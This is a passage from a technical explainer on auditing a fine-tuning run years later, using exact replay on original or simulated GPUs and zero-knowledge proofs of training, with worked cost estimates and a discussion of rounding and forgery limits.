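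In the example, the company and the auditor would first find the earliest of the 200 checkpoints on which they disagree. Both would then rerun the segment before it, hashing the state after every step, to find the earliest disputed step. Finally, they would compare hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step. If they agree on the inputs to a matrix multiplication but not on its output, a referee can do the multiplication and see who is right. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

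If either the company or the auditor is honest, the procedure always decides in the honest party's favour. It can't protect the hospital if both lie. It also requires the run to be exactly reproducible.

### When the original GPUs are gone

A hospital that has doubts in 2035 may have trouble finding working H100s for the replay. If the company made the run reproducible across hardware, the auditor can use whatever chips are available. Otherwise the auditor needs either a simulation of the old chip or a test that tolerates rounding differences.

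Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's matrix units round and in what order they add. On the older Ampere chips, for example, the unit adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, whereas on Hopper chips such as the H100 it adds all 16 at once. They used these findings to write CPU software that matched the units' results exactly in all 100,000 tests with small random matrices. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) also describes software models of these units that match real chips to the last bit, so how the units compute can still be known after the hardware is gone.

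The simulation is slow. Simulating an H100's multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took about 48 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. With records of 1,000 tokens, one step of the example run involves as much arithmetic as about 39,000 such multiplications, which would take 22 days to simulate. One segment would take six years on one processor, or about two days on a thousand. Badash and colleagues haven't optimised their software and think it could run on GPUs, so the simulation may become much faster.

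The simulation also doesn't cover attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to each other, and Badash and colleagues haven't yet used it to replay a whole model. The auditor would have to know how NVIDIA's software divided up each large calculation, and Arun and colleagues note that the library they compared against is closed source. For now, simulation is more realistic for settling a dispute over one multiplication than for replaying a segment.

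The auditor can instead replay the run on a newer GPU and accept a close match, with the risks already described. A second test depends less on exact arithmetic. A model often does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the auditor can check whether each checkpoint does so on the batches recorded just before it. Srivastava and colleagues caution that models may not always behave this way. Requiring a record to pass both tests would still make a false one harder to construct.

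The best precaution is to replay the run early. An auditor could replay the entire run in 2026, while H100s are easy to rent, sign the result and record it in a public log. A reader in 2035 would have to trust that auditor, but wouldn't need the old hardware or an Intel signature.

### What a matching replay doesn't establish

An exact replay shows that the recorded inputs lead to the final weights. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), showing that no other plausible record leads to them is a separate task. The replay also starts from the base model, so even a perfect replay of the fine-tuning won't reveal whether the base model was trained on pirated books.

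Replay can't show that the company did no other training either. It might have trained 50 models and documented only the one that looked best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses proving such negative claims by accounting for all the work that a set of chips did, known as compute accounting, but says the technology still needs research and development. The company could account for its 2025 compute only if it had kept suitable records for all its chips at the time.

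Replay also requires the company to give up some of the secrecy it wanted from the enclave. Each checkpoint contains all the model's weights, so an auditor who checks even one segment gets nearly all of the model's value. Checking 45 segments also exposes 22.5% of the training records. One benefit is that the auditor can inspect the data and may notice pirated books in a supposedly licensed dataset. A company that can't accept this exposure would need a neutral machine, a newer enclave or a cryptographic proof that hides the data from the auditor.

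Differentially private training makes replay harder because the auditor can't reproduce the steps without the random noise the program added to protect individual records. But someone who knows the noise can subtract it, so the auditor has to be someone the patients would trust with their data.

Finally, replay can't undo a leak. If an attacker copied patient records from the enclave in December 2025, the attacker will still have them even if every replayed segment matches.

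## Can a cryptographic proof be produced after the fact?

A company that won't show an auditor its weights or training records can do the recomputation itself and produce a proof of training. Anyone can check this file to confirm that the recorded training leads to the final weights, without seeing the weights or the data. No chip signs the file, so a broken enclave doesn't affect it, and the company can make it years after the run if the transcript survives. For the example run, proving every step might cost around $430,000 with published methods, and proving a few dozen random steps about $1,000. Either way, the company first has to account for how its GPUs rounded numbers in 2025.

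### What the company proves

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) describes a proof of training as a way to certify that someone trained a model on a committed dataset with a prescribed algorithm. In the example, everyone would see commitments to the dataset, the base model, the settings and the final weights. The company would prove that it knows records, their order and a series of intermediate states that match these commitments and follow the update rule at all 20,000 steps.

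Such a proof should be succinct, meaning much quicker to check than the training was to run, and zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in cryptocurrency often call any succinct proof "zero-knowledge", so a company with secrets should check that its proof system has both properties.

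### One training step as equations

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and predicts the value w·x. A training record has x = 2 and the correct answer y = 10, and the learning rate is 1/8. One step of gradient descent then consists of four equations, where p is the prediction, e the error, g the gradient and w′ the new weight:

p = w·x, or 6 = 3·2

e = p − y, or −4 = 6 − 10

g = e·x, or −8 = −4·2

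8·(w − w′) = g, or 8·(3 − 4) = −8

The new weight is 4. If the company claimed it was 5, no values of p, e and g would satisfy all four equations.

A language model has matrices in place of these numbers and far more equations, and its optimizer adds some of its own. For AdamW, a common version of Adam, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* replaces the last equation with these:

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

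v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w′ = w − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

Here m and v are the running averages, m̂ and v̂ are their new values after Adam corrects for starting them at zero, η is the learning rate, λ is a factor that shrinks the weights slightly, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Checking billions of equations one by one would take as long as the training, so the prover combines them into polynomials and commits to those. The verifier asks for the polynomials' values at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a tiny fraction of points, so a prover whose numbers break any equation will almost certainly fail. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *VeriLoRA*, draws each coordinate of that point from about 2²⁵⁴ values. The prover can derive the random point from a hash of its own commitments, so the proof is a file that anyone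 can check later without contacting the company.

Exponentials and square roots are hard to express as polynomials. For these, the prover and verifier use a public table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each of its secret pairs appears in the table. A single table covering every possible exponent would be enormous, so Liao and colleagues split each exponent into five parts, look up each part in a table of 65,536 entries and multiply the results. This works because e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b.

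### From one step to 20,000

The step proofs form a chain in which each step must start from the state where the previous one ended. A reader could check 20,000 proofs in turn, but the company can also merge them. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the company can prove that it checked two proofs and found both valid. Repeating this in pairs reduces 20,000 proofs to one in 15 rounds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* merged 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds.

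That system generates its proofs during training, but the equations don't depend on when or where anyone solves them. In 2028, the company could load a checkpoint, recompute the next 100 steps to recover the intermediate values, and prove each step. It could use any computer, including one whose enclave keys Intel has revoked.

A later proof can be much harder to produce if the company lodged only SHA-256 hashes in 2025. Proof systems handle ordinary hashes such as SHA-256 inefficiently because these work on individual bits. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead uses hash functions designed for proofs. With only SHA-256 hashes, the company would have to prove that each 98 GB state matches its hash, a computation of about 1.5 billion SHA-256 blocks per state. An auditor could instead confirm that an old and a new commitment cover the same file, but would have to see the file. The company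 can avoid the problem by lodging a second root during the run, made with a hash suited to proofs.

### What proofs have cost so far

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves gradient descent on deep networks one iteration at a time. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen took 882 seconds per iteration for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 20,000 steps would take 204 days for a network about 700 times smaller than the example model. Liu and Sharma cite another system that needs less than a second per update for 10 million parameters, but still consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical.

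Liao and colleagues moved to language models in August 2025. Using one A100 GPU, they proved one fine-tuning step on one training example in 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Producing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The step updated small adapters in one part of each layer, using plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

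*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports much lower figures of 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on adapter size, on a server with two to four GPUs. Its standard batch has 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about as many tokens as a step of the example run. These figures are hard to reconcile with the slower ones. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove only the forward pass of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on one sequence of 512 tokens. Proving a whole training step on 64 longer sequences should take far longer, unless the model is very small or the proof omits much of the computation. The slower figures are safer for planning.

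In *zkLLMPoT*, the company commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks some text, and the company proves how well the model predicts that text. Despite the paper's title, this doesn't prove that any training took place, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the result as a guarantee of a model's provenance. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run. It reached 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, a figure they obtained by adding up the times of separately measured operations.

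The hospital could still use a proof of the model's error. An auditor could pick passages from pirated books and ask the company to prove the model's error on them, which the company could do without revealing its weights. An unusually low error would suggest that the model had memorised the passages. A normal error would not prove that the books were absent from the training data.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids verifying the whole training process, by proving that a model is close to the optimum for its data. That suits simple models with a single best solution, but a language model has no single optimum to compare it with.

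### An estimate for the example run

In Liao and colleagues' tests, the commitments for a model with 7 billion parameters took 232 seconds. If the proof takes about 170 seconds, a value between their results for smaller and larger models, one training record needs roughly 400 seconds of A100 time. Applying this estimate to the example run, which used 128 records per step, assumes that 128 records take 128 times as long as one, and that a record of 1,000 tokens takes as long as one of theirs.

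| What the company proves | Time on one A100 | Cost at an assumed $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 14 hours | $21 |
| 45 random steps | 27 days | $960 |
| One segment of 100 steps | 59 days | $2,100 |
| 45 random segments | 7.3 years | $96,000 |
| All 20,000 steps | 32 years | $430,000 |

The company can prove many steps in parallel, because replay supplies the state at the start of each. With 1,000 GPUs, the full proof would take about 12 days. It would use thousands of times more computing than the original training, but a company might pay for it if a large contract or a lawsuit depended on the result.

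The example run updated every weight, so the company would have to commit to 7 billion weights and 14 billion running averages after each step. Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for commitments, so this would add about 46 minutes to a 14-hour step. The equations for Adam would add more time, but proving a whole batch together could save some, since every record in it uses the same weights. The estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of several.

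Proving only a random sample of steps takes much less computation, but the chance of catching cheating depends on how many steps were false. A sample of 45 steps would have about a 90% chance of including at least one false step if 5% of the steps were false, but only a 0.2% chance if a single step was. Replaying a sample has the same weakness, but an auditor who checks proofs does not see the weights or the records.

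Sampling single steps requires a commitment to the state after every step. If the company committed only to its 200 checkpoints in 2025, it can replay the segments in 2028 and commit to the states in between before the auditor draws the sample. The 2025 checkpoints still fix both ends of each segment. The replay must reach each checkpoint exactly, because the company can't prove a gap between the replayed state and the checkpoint.

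### Attestations and proofs compared

Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, treat attestations as a kind of proof and compare them with cryptographic ones:

| | Hardware attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | Less than 10% on top of the computation | Several orders of magnitude more than the computation |
| Size | About 640 bytes for AMD SEV-SNP and 2,355 bytes for Intel SGX, compressed | As little as 64 bytes; about 9 KB for large computations with the Nova system |
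| Time to check | 13 and 27 milliseconds on a laptop | Less than 1 millisecond; about 100 milliseconds with Nova |
| What the reader has to trust | The chip's design, manufacture, supply chain and operation, and its firmware | Mathematical assumptions and specialised proof software |
| Effect of an undetected hardware error | Possibly a valid attestation of a false result | A proof that fails the check |
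| Who can see the private inputs | Ideally nobody outside the enclave | Whoever produces the proof |

Attestations and cryptographic proofs are both small and quick to check, so storing and checking them for ten years is easy. Proofs take much more computation to produce. The company has to obtain an attestation during the run, when doing so takes little computation, but it can put off the proof until someone doubts the attestation, and may never need to produce one.

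The last row could be a problem if a publisher had encrypted its books for the enclave alone, because whoever produces the proof has to read them. In that case, the company could run the proof software inside a newer enclave. If someone later broke that enclave, the books might leak, but the proof would still be valid.

### The rounding problem

The example run used 16-bit floating-point numbers, while most proof systems work with whole numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 1 + 0.003 equals 1, because the next number the format can represent is about 1.0078. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* by default multiplies each number by 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and rounds it, so 1 becomes 16,384, 0.003 becomes 49, and their sum is 16,433, or about 1.003. If the transcript contains the GPU's answer of 1, the honest company can't satisfy the proof system's equation.

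A company can avoid this by training with the proof system's arithmetic from the start. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, this and other approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%. That increase is small, but a company can't switch to this arithmetic in 2028 for a model it trained in 2025.

For an old run, the company could prove only that each recorded result is close to the fixed-point result. Such a proof has the same weakness as a replay that accepts small differences, and the tolerance can be loose. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calculates the tolerance for each updated weight by adding the permitted errors together, and the default error for one function alone is 0.003. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.0001 or less per step. If the software applies the tolerance as the paper defines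 it, a forger could move a weight 30 times as far as it should go, or in the wrong direction, and still pass.

Fixed-point numbers can also be too coarse to record the changes training makes to the weights. With 14 binary digits after the point, the smallest possible change is about 0.00006. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which is common when a company updates every weight, most changes would round to zero. The paper suggests 20 digits for larger models, which would be enough to record these changes.

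The company could instead prove the GPU's own arithmetic, including each rounding. This suits an old run best, because the equations would describe what the hardware did and the proof would need no tolerance. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions existing systems that support floating-point operations. But rounding depends on individual bits, and Russinovich and colleagues note that some operations need an equation for every bit of their inputs. The company would also have to know the order in which the GPU added its numbers. Badash and colleagues have worked this out for NVIDIA's matrix units, but not for a whole training program.

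Das and colleagues instead let both the prover and the verifier calculate approximately. The verifier always accepts an honest prover's answer if it lies within a small distance of the exact result, and almost always rejects any answer beyond a larger distance. The method sets the limit for each check by working backwards from the inputs, so small errors can't build up unnoticed.

This is a theoretical result for computations that use only additions and multiplications, so a language model's other functions would need approximations. The required precision also grows roughly in proportion to the number of sequential operations, which makes the method better suited to a single step than to a whole run. A proof would show that the recorded weights are close to the result of exact arithmetic, but the hospital wants to know whether the 2025 run produced them. Rounding to 16 bits could also move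 the weights from a run carried out as claimed further from the exact result than the proof allows.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof doesn't show when the run happened, so the reader still needs a log entry from 2025. Like a replay, it can't show that the committed data were the only data used to train the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* can prove that the data followed certain rules, for instance that no more than 5% of the records in each pass came from a medical category. Each committed record also includes a licence identifier, but the proof covers only the labels, so a pirated book labelled as licensed would pass.

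The proof also depends on the equations being right. If the programmer in the four-equation example forgot the second one, e = p − y, a forger could choose any error, and so reach any new weight, with a proof that passes every check.

*zkLoRA* seems to contain a related mistake. Each layer of its model adds a processed copy of its input to the input itself, so the gradient should have a term for each. The paper's formula has only the term for the processed copy. If the software follows that formula, it will produce valid proofs of the wrong gradient. Someone has to review the equations as carefully as an auditor reviews an attested training program.

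Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from a secret and then destroys the secret. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, much as a thief can forge quotes with a stolen attestation key. Liao and colleagues' commitments don't need this setup, but they rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve that problem, allowing a forger to make false proofs that pass.

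A log entry from before forgery became possible would help, as it would with a quote. The company could also switch to a proof system based on hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Russinovich and colleagues say that quantum-resistant proofs are less efficient and less mature, but that changing proof software is quicker than changing the hardware behind attestations. If the transcript and its hash-based commitments survive, the company can prove the same 2025 run again with the new system.
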